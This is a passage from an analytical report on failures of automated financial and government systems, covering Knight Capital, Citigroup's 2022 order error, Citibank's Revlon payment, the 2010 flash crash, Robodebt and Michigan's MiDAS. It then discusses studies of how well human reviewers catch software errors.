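SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the step that counted executed shares to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change broke Power Peg. If switched on, it would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

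In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. An order with this setting would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

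Between 8:01 and 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC regards the e-mails as a missed chance to fix the fault before the market opened.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. The old code received 212 small customer orders, which SMARS turned into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

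At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades the system couldn't match to a customer. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. If these positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit in about a second. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

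Staff then tried to find the fault while SMARS was still sending orders. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven working servers, presumably because they suspected the latest change. That left the old code on all eight, so new orders started Power Peg on those seven as well.

It took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. Knight lost over $460 million on 4 million trades, an average of about $115 per trade. Other investors also got worse or better prices than they should have. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

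Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it lost in the accident. The SEC's announcement (2013) describes the case as the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the orders they send to exchanges.

The SEC argues that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the accident. That is probably true, but it is easier to identify the missing check afterwards than to know beforehand which of many possible checks will matter. The SEC's criticism of how Knight handled an earlier accident is stronger. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

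### Citigroup in London, 2 May 2022

Whereas Knight's accident began with a technician and a server, Citigroup's began when a trader typed a number into the wrong box. The main account is the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, also published a *Final Notice* (2024).

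The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order-entry program had one field for the value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units of an index. The trader entered 58 million in the units field. At about $7,700 a unit, this created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the size, but in a field that showed the wrong figure. This field multiplied the number of units by the index price. A data feed was down that morning, so the program used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

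The order-entry program had two *hard limits*, which are restrictions enforced by code that neither the user nor the deciding software can override. They blocked any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. There was no hard limit on the basket as a whole, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA traced what happened to the 349 stock orders in the basket:

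| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits blocked them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading program did not accept them, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading program started them and later suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trading program never suspended them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard limits blocked more than half of the basket by value, but the remaining $196 billion was over 3,000 times the intended sale. These orders averaged about $670 million each, well below the $2 billion limit. The average order in a correct basket would have been about $166,000.

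Before the orders left the order-entry program, a window showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 warnings about hard limits, and the rest were soft warnings, which the trader could override all at once without reading them. One soft warning should have shown the total value of the basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the program could not find the total. The trader overrode the soft warnings. A final window then showed the correct total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

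An earlier incident may help to explain this. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk, Delta One, closed a similar warning window and sent orders with the wrong price limits. According to the PRA, that trader said the window appeared frequently because of problems with data and price limits. People have a reason to stop reading a warning that mostly appears when nothing is seriously wrong.

The trading program worked as Citigroup expected. It divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, sized according to how much of the stock usually traded at that time. It began at 08:56:40 and had sold $1.4 billion of shares by 09:10:30, when the trader cancelled the basket. That was about 24 times the intended sale but less than 1% of the $189 billion the program had accepted. Because the program sold slowly, the trader had time to notice the mistake. Even so, an index of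 European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the program starting.

The program could also suspend an order if the stock's price moved by more than a set threshold. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic, when markets were volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the program suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that at 5% it would have suspended more orders and sold less.

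Monitoring staff did not catch the mistake. The team that normally watched these orders had staff on leave and had passed its duties to another team eight minutes before the warnings appeared. The second team did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, it phoned other desks at the firm and read news services to find out what was happening in the market. A third team's system filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an e-mail about the problem at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later because nobody had replied.

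The trader found the error without help. At 09:07, a separate risk screen showed that the desk's position was negative $800 million and falling fast. The trader had expected it to be about positive $1.1 billion. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

### Citibank and Revlon, August 2020

In the third accident, three people approved a payment before it left the bank. This report includes the case because human approval is the usual alternative to letting software act alone. The facts come from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). They are better tested than the facts in the other cases because a trial court had heard the evidence and most of them were undisputed.

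Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, Revlon wanted to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Some lenders were also exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, so Citibank had to update its records of what Revlon owed each lender.

The easiest way to pay the lenders only the interest in Citibank's payment program, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff would send the interest to the lenders and the $894 million of principal to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank.

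Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by default. To keep the principal inside, the user had to enter the bank's internal wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. Citibank's manual explained this, but the employee who entered the payment, the one who checked it and the manager who gave final approval all believed that filling in PRINCIPAL was enough. The first employee filled in only that field, and the other two thought the entry was correct. The manager replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account.

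Flexcube then displayed a warning that did not give an amount: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning would have made sense for a correct transaction too. The checker clicked "YES", and about $902 million went out, nearly all of it Citibank's own money.

Three approvals may offer much less protection than they appear to. Suppose each person misses a given error one time in 100. If they miss errors independently, one error in a million gets past all three. But if all three have the same wrong belief about the screen, they will all miss any error that follows from it, and so would any additional approver who shared that belief.

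The checker found the discrepancy the next morning, about 15 hours after the payment, during a routine comparison of expected and actual cash movements. At first the manager warned colleagues that the Flexcube software was not working properly. By early afternoon he had learned that it had worked as configured, and at about 2:25 p.m. the bank began asking the lenders for its money back.

Citibank accidentally repaid Revlon's lenders in full. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong incentive to keep the money because Revlon was in serious financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

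Citibank sued, and in 2021 the district court ruled that the lenders could keep the money. New York law normally requires people to return mistaken payments, but it makes an exception for some creditors who receive what they are owed. The court held that the exception applied because the lenders had received exactly the amount of their loans, had not caused the mistake and had no notice of it. In September 2022, more than two years after the payment, the Court of Appeals overturned this ruling and sent the case back to the district court. It held that the lenders did have notice of the mistake, and that they had no right to repayment in August 2020 because the loan was not due for another three years.

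### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Investigators could trace each of the first three accidents to a mistake by one firm. The flash crash is harder to explain because it came from interactions among many traders' programs and decisions.

On the day of the 2010 Flash Crash, American share indexes had already fallen by more than 4% amid worries about Greek debt. That afternoon they dropped another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, briefly erasing $1 trillion of market value.

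*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is a report by the staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The two commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions. In the passage that Mother Jones (2010) quotes, the report describes how a large investor, which the magazine identifies as the fund company Waddell & Reed, started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The investor set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

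Such a rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers, but volume can rise without any new demand. In an invented example, a trading firm buys 1,000 contracts and resells them to another firm, which does the same, until the contracts have changed hands five times in a minute. The recorded volume is 5,000, so the program sells 450 contracts in the next minute instead of 90, although nobody wants to hold more of them. Something like this seems to have happened. CNNMoney reports that high-speed traders and others absorbed the first sales, and that the program responded to rising volume by selling faster.

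A sale of this size would usually take about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes, according to a New York Times article that Posner summarises in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. Selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume requires total trading of about 833,000 contracts, which is about 2,800 a minute over five hours or about 42,000 a minute over 20 minutes. The program sold so fast because trading volume was high, and its own sales probably added to that volume.

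The fall then spread to shares through arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. When futures become cheaper than the shares they represent, these traders buy the futures and sell the shares, which pushes share prices down too.

Accounts written just after the staff report disagreed about the cause. Mother Jones and the article that Posner summarises both attributed the crash to the one large sale. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". He pointed out that traders had been nervous all day and that buyers were already hard to find when the sale began.

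These explanations are partly compatible. If the same sale would have passed without much trouble on a calm day, the sale alone was not enough to cause a crash. The market had been nervous for hours without collapsing, so nervousness alone does not explain the timing. A single event is not enough to determine how much each contributed. The investor's program apparently followed its instructions, so if there was an error at the start, it was the human decision to have the program sell without regard to price or time in a nervous market.

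### How the accidents compare

| | Origin | Speed | Detection | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Old code on one of eight servers | 4 million trades in 45 minutes | Staff saw the positions at once but not their cause | Knight lost over $460 million on the positions |
| Citigroup, 2022 | A number in the wrong field | $1.4 billion sold in 14 minutes | The trader noticed after about 11 minutes | The trader cancelled the unsold part, and Citigroup lost $48 million |
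| Citibank, 2020 | Two empty fields | $894 million sent by mistake at once | The checker noticed after about 15 hours | Lenders returned $385 million and disputed about $500 million |
| Flash crash, 2010 | A sale with no price or time limit in a nervous market | A further 5–6% fall within minutes | The fall was visible immediately | Prices recovered almost as quickly |

All four accidents are hard to classify as either human or software errors. People missed a server, typed in the wrong field, misunderstood a screen and chose a risky instruction. The software then acted on what they had done, on a scale no clerk could have matched. Knight's software also had a fault, but people had created it seven years earlier and then accidentally activated it.

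Fast detection matters most when a fault is still producing errors, and even then it helps only if someone can stop the program before understanding what is wrong with it. Knight's staff saw a problem immediately, but the firm lost about $10 million for every minute they spent looking for the cause. Citibank took by far the longest to notice its mistake, but the loss did not grow overnight because the mistake was limited to a single batch of payments.

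The chance of getting money back depended a lot on who had received it. Citibank knew every recipient and could ask each to return the payment, which many did. Knight and Citigroup had traded on exchanges with many other investors. Citigroup could cancel the sell orders that had not yet gone through, but it had to bear the loss on the rest.

Warnings did little in these cases. Knight's staff received 97 e-mails, Citigroup's trader received 711 messages, and Citibank's checker saw a warning that applied equally to the right payment and the wrong one. The Citigroup trader and the Citibank checker discovered their firms' errors by comparing what had happened with what they expected. The trader knew roughly what the desk's position should be, and the checker was matching expected payments to actual ones. Knight had no automatic version of this check. The SEC criticised the firm for not comparing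 the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it, a comparison that would have exposed the fault almost immediately.

### Why accident reports give no error rate

Accident reports, like the EY survey in the first section, leave out the decisions that went well. The SEC did not count how many software updates brokers installed without trouble in 2012, so its account of Knight's failure on 1 August can't show whether such failures were common or Knight was extremely unlucky.

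The count of errors is also incomplete, because small losses and near misses rarely get a public investigation. The PRA's notice on the 2022 accident lists several earlier incidents at Citigroup. In one, in May 2021, a Citigroup program generated 1,066,493 orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second. The firm had deliberately switched off a duplicate check, and a software bug meant that this also disabled the control that should have stopped repeated orders. The disabled control gave no warning, and an outside exchange noticed the problem first. The failure looks much like Knight's, but the PRA mentions no large loss, and the incident might never have become public without the 2022 accident, in which a trader typed a number in the wrong field.

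Another incident on the list began when staff reworked an order that an automatic limit had correctly rejected. In May 2018 Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, so that the two trades cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, without a price limit. They didn't notice the rejected sale until after the close. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

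Reporting only large losses also biases the comparison between people and software. In the earlier example of a firm making a million payments a year, nobody would publicly investigate the clerks' £50 errors. But if a thousand such firms used software with a 2% yearly risk of a serious fault, about 20 would have one each year, and some of those faults might lead to a public report. Someone who read only the reports would conclude that clerks were safer, although the clerks' expected losses would be much larger if firms found each software fault within a day.

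Accident reports are better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does. One case is enough to show that three approvals can fail to stop a $900 million mistake, or that a hard limit on each order can let through an absurdly large basket. A firm can then check for the same weakness without knowing how often it causes losses.

Firms also have internal records that do not depend on an accident. In November 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors tested 31 controls on its Delta One business and, according to the PRA, judged 61% of them effective. This percentage does not measure how often trades go wrong. It also gives each control the same weight, although a single limit on basket size would have prevented the basket error of 2 May 2022.

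## Inquiries into automated debt and benefit decisions

A firm that loses money through a software fault has a strong reason to look for the cause. A government department that bills someone by mistake may not notice any loss, because the false debt can look like recovered money until the person billed proves it wrong. Two schemes that issued false debts, in Australia and Michigan, led to official reviews detailed enough to show how the errors arose. Both schemes seem to have relied on fixed rules. A Deloitte partner who studied the Australian scheme for the public inquiry found no artificial intelligence in it, only "relatively basic" automation, according to The New Daily (2023).

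### How averaging creates a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with what their employers had told the tax office, and demanded repayment where the two did not match. The tax data gave one total for a period, often the whole financial year, and the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*.

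Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of A$600. To keep the rules simple, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in a fortnight. The software spreads her income over the whole year:

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight.

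With that income, her benefit would have been

A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$200.

She owes nothing, but the software calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, or A$5,200 in total. The department also charged a 10% penalty, which brings the bill to A$5,720.

The software also underestimates her income while she was working, but this doesn't help her, because she received no benefit then. Averaging can also understate a real debt. Suppose instead that she had hidden her wages and drawn the benefit only while she was working. She would owe the full A$600 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$7,800, but the software would calculate only A$5,200.

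The result also depended on the dates the employer had given the tax office. If her employer had recorded the exact six months, the software would have divided her earnings by 13 fortnights, arrived at A$2,000 a fortnight and found no debt. But employers only had to specify the financial year.

Averaging income works for people with steady wages, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge wrote that senior officials and the minister should have seen this.

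### Fewer checks and many more cases

The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but a mismatch used to be only a reason to open a file. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, described the older procedure in its 2023 report, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview. Each year, compliance officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases, read the files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for more pay details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, or about 14 times as many per year.

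The expected savings depended on involving almost no staff. If a recipient did not explain the mismatch, the software averaged the income and raised the debt. Officials had reason to expect this would happen often, because only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots. Letters went to old addresses, since some of the debts were five years old. Other people logged in and confirmed that the yearly total was right, without being warned that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

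Disproving a debt was hard. A recipient might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for six months. Some employers had closed. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and the debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. The Commission also heard evidence that the department refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

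Under these conditions, the number of corrected debts is a poor measure of how many were wrong. If the department sends false debts to 1,000 people, 40% of them respond, and half of those can find the evidence, the department cancels 200 debts and the other 800 stand. A manager who counted only the corrections would calculate an error rate of 20%, even though every debt was wrong.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases without appealing, but continued to use averaging in others. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn about them. When one recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

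The government stopped raising debts from averaged tax data alone in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government agreed in 2020 to refund or cancel the debts.

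The court approved the latest settlement on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, and adds to A$112 million from 2021. People from whom the government recovered too much can accept a fixed A$1,750 or try to prove larger losses. The court expects the last payments in July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government plans to exempt the money from tax and from income tests, which might otherwise reduce recipients' benefits.

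SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and the number of registered claimants at about 125,000. The total matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. But about A$1 billion of the total is money the government never collected, and A$751 million is money it collected and had to return. The settlements alone come to about A$660 million, and the full cost would also include the unknown cost of running and defending the scheme.

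### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud by people claiming benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS could find someone guilty of fraud and set the penalty without any employee examining the case. FOX 17 (2016) reported that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

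The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. Michigan Building Trades (2017) gives the first results, in which 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93%, turned out not to be fraud. The final figures, in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 cases in which the accused person had not appealed:

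| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| MiDAS started the case and referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The comparison doesn't establish that investigators halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. They may have received the cases with the strongest evidence, which would make their benefit look larger than it was, or the most doubtful ones, which would make it look smaller. MiDAS also started every case, so the figures don't show what investigators would have found on their own. Some investigators may have accepted its accusations without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

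Investigators could also repeat the software's mistake. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in an interim review of cases with some staff involvement, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings by May 2017. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, averaging would assign $462 to every week, making honest claims for the seven weeks without work look false.

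The boundary between cases with and without staff involvement is uncertain. In May the agency counted about 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement", which could mean anything from a full investigation to a quick look. By August the count had fallen to 22,589, although the total number of cases had grown from roughly 50,000 to 62,784. The agency did not explain the change in its August announcement.

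A person whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money. The agency wrote in August that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. It had an interest in describing its mistakes this way, and the interim figures suggest that it reversed many of the findings because it lacked adequate evidence. When averaging had led to the accusation, the agency reversed the finding unless an employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. Some of these people may therefore have committed fraud that nobody could prove, but accusing them without adequate evidence was still an error.

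Few of the accused appealed. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals and reviewed another 62,784, so appeals made up about 7% of the total. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals alone would have shown errors in only 7% of cases, yet the agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports one reason for the low number of appeals: the state auditor found in 2014 that inadequate notices kept people from appealing in time. The fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of the cases that reached an appeal.

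Human decisions are not a reliable benchmark here. In the year to September 2016, after the agency had stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions they heard. That figure may overstate how often staff were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong, new evidence often emerges at hearings, and some of the disputed decisions may have dated from the MiDAS period.

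### Errors in the code and errors in the policy

Officials specified the averaging used in Robodebt, and the software carried it out as they intended. Their error of judgement became systematic when the software applied it, and testing the program against its specification would not have exposed the problem. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, did something close to this kind of test. He examined the scheme's business rules and concluded that it raised accurate debts based on the available information. The departments had assured him that averaging was lawful, and one of them had considerable input into his report.

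Robodebt also had coding errors. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared. It could also count the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name in two records, turning A$26,000 into A$52,000. Even with all of these errors corrected, the woman in the example would have had the same false debt of A$5,200.

The causes in Michigan were more mixed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major fault in importing data, so MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. But the agency also chose to average wages and to let a program decide whether someone had committed fraud. A mismatch between two wage figures cannot establish the intent to deceive that fraud requires.

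One objection is that the software was incidental, because people designed both schemes and kept them going. The Australian evidence for this is strong. Government lawyers raised doubts in 2014 about whether averaging was legal. A February 2015 briefing to ministers said the scheme would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed. By early 2017, newspapers were reporting many false debts and the Australian Council of Social Service had explained the flaw to the responsible minister in writing, but ministers defended the scheme. In August 2018, an outside law firm wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and the department that had asked for the opinion never had it finalised.

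Staff could also raise false debts without automation. In 2015, staff running a manual version of the scheme relied on the same tax data when people did not respond.

The objection is persuasive about blame, but it understates how much the software added to the harm. At the old pace of 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have handled about 80,000 cases in four years. Even if every review had produced a false debt, fewer than a fifth as many people would have been affected as the 433,000 who were. Officers following the older procedure would also have asked the woman or her employer when she had worked, and cleared up the mismatch. Automation allowed the department to skip that question while sending out 20,000 notices a week.

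Human review can also harm honest claimants when there are too many cases, because a payment delayed for months can do as much damage as a false debt. Michigan's auditors found that by December 2022 the unemployment agency had not made payments related to nearly 80% of about 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Pandemic claims probably explain much of the backlog.

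### What inquiries can establish

A public inquiry can uncover what officials knew, which an error rate can't show. Before the Robodebt commission began, the judge who approved the 2021 settlement had seen little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The commission received more than 958,000 documents, heard 115 witnesses, and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. Its documents supported a new claim that officials had known of the illegality or been recklessly indifferent to it. This claim was part of the basis for the larger settlement in 2026, but the case never went to trial, so no court has decided whether the claim was true.

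The inquiry did not establish how many of the 433,000 people owed nothing. Their debts were unlawful because of how the department had calculated them, but some people had been overpaid. The 2026 settlement has a category for people whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government had collected. Robodebt therefore has no error rate to compare with Michigan's 85%. The Commission's overview also gives no figure for how often compliance officers made mistakes in their 20,000 yearly reviews, so there is no human baseline.

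Michigan's review is better evidence of how often errors occurred because it covered the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and also counted those that people had appealed. But it looked only at people the agency had accused. To learn how much fraud MiDAS missed, the agency would also have had to check a sample of the claims MiDAS accepted.

Like the accident reports, these two cases can't show how ordinary automated schemes perform, because only apparent failures lead to inquiries. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a public body to monitor and audit automated decisions, which could help solve this problem. If the body picked schemes at random, including some that had drawn no complaints, it could measure how often they make mistakes. The Commission also recommended a clear way for people to seek review, and publication of the business rules so that independent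 experts could examine them. An expert who read that the software divided a year's income by 26 could quickly see that this would give the wrong fortnightly income for someone who had worked only half the year.

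## Studies of whether human review catches errors

After a failure like Robodebt, people often propose having a person check each decision before it takes effect. Suppose software makes 10,000 payment decisions, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer who examines them all catches 70% of the errors and wrongly stops 1% of the sound payments. She would stop 14 errors and about 100 sound payments, and six errors would get through.

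Only about one in eight of the payments the reviewer stops is wrong. If the firm holds each stopped payment while somebody phones the customer, it makes 114 calls to catch 14 errors, which may be worthwhile. The result is much worse if the reviewer's decision is final, as when an underwriter declines loans that the software would have approved. The reviewer then corrects 14 of the software's 20 errors but makes about 100 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to about 106.

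A reviewer with the final say reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*,

where *p* is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of those that she catches, and *f* the share of sound decisions that she overturns. With *h* at 70% and *f* at 1%, the software must be wrong in more than about 1.4% of cases before her changes do more good than harm. If it were wrong in 5% of cases, she would cut the errors from 500 to about 245. The same person can therefore improve poor software and make good software worse.

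### Checking every decision or a sample

Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but a wrong payment usually costs far more than a needless phone call. Suppose a wrong payment costs £640, a needless hold costs £5, and each check takes 50p of staff time. A reviewer who checks 10,000 decisions and stops 14 wrong payments saves £8,960. If she also makes 100 needless holds, the holds cost £500 and the checks £5,000, leaving a gain of £3,460. If better software makes only two errors in 10,000 decisions, her review saves about £900 but still costs £5,500. Checking every case can therefore stop being worthwhile as software improves, even if the reviewer stays equally alert.

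Checking a sample is enough to find many systematic errors. The firm in the earlier example, which makes 2,740 payments a day, could check one in 100 at random. These 27 checks a day would cost about £14. If a fault then made every payment wrong, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would catch one after about 143 payments on average, or a little over an hour. The same checks would catch fewer than one in 100 scattered errors, so a firm that also wants to catch those needs another method.

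A second reviewer helps most if her mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. She would then catch 70% of the six remaining errors and miss about two, while delaying roughly another 100 sound payments. If both reviewers misread the same misleading screen, as all three did at Citibank, the second may miss all six. As with double entry, the second reviewer should record her own decision before she sees the first reviewer's.

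### Why reviewers agree too easily

Automation bias, the tendency to agree too easily with a machine, is hard to detect from a firm's ordinary records. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would agree with the software in 9,980 of 10,000 cases, and someone who approved everything unread would agree in all 10,000, so an agreement rate of 99.9% is weak evidence of either careful or careless review. A better test is to plant known errors among the real cases. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 61% and 79%.

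Accurate software may make reviewers less careful. A reviewer who checks 200 cases a day sees an error every two and a half days on average if the software errs in 20 of every 10,000 cases, but only once every five working weeks if it errs in two. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people have less reason to make an effort as AI gets better, so a more accurate system can produce worse results when a person is involved. Suppose one system errs in 10% of cases and an alert reviewer catches 60% of the errors, which leaves four errors in every 100 decisions. If another system errs in only 5% of cases but its bored reviewer catches just 10% of the errors, 4.5 remain.

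Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. In their summary of the study in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) report that recruiters screened résumés less well when they trusted a high-performing AI too much. Hiring differs from finance, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but a payments clerk checking the work of a high-performing AI has the same reason to stop looking closely.

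People can also make the opposite mistake, called *algorithm aversion*, and reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement. Either mistake can make a person and a machine together perform worse than the better of the two alone. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was the better of the two, but the combination tended to outperform both when the person was better.

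That pattern fits the formula above, since a person with weaker judgement than the software will usually overturn more right decisions than wrong ones. However, the experiments date from before mid-2023, and few of them resemble a bank's daily work. "The better of the two" is also a demanding comparison, because a firm often doesn't know in advance which is better.

### Loan officers who know more than the model

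A reviewer has a better chance of improving on software if she has information the software doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with professional radiologists. Showing them an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. In lending, this kind of information is mostly soft information.

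Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. These suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose statistical model gave each customer a credit score and recommended how much credit to allow. In November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended amount, and told them to use it to apply their own expertise and private information.

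By February 2019, suppliers with the slider had increased their departures from the recommended amounts by 18% more than the other group had. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and the slider didn't raise their total lending. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other group's customers, so on average the suppliers' changes seem to have been well judged.

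All of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. The extra freedom made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones on social media, perhaps because the model already had enough data about them. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more orders. They may have accepted the risk deliberately to sell more.

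The experiment is strong evidence that more freedom to depart from a model can help, but it doesn't measure how many of the model's errors people caught. Suppliers without the slider could already depart from the model, and before the experiment the average supplier's lending differed from the recommendation by 62%. Part of the improvement was in scores that Credit2B's own model produced. The study period was short, and Costello served on the company's advisory board.

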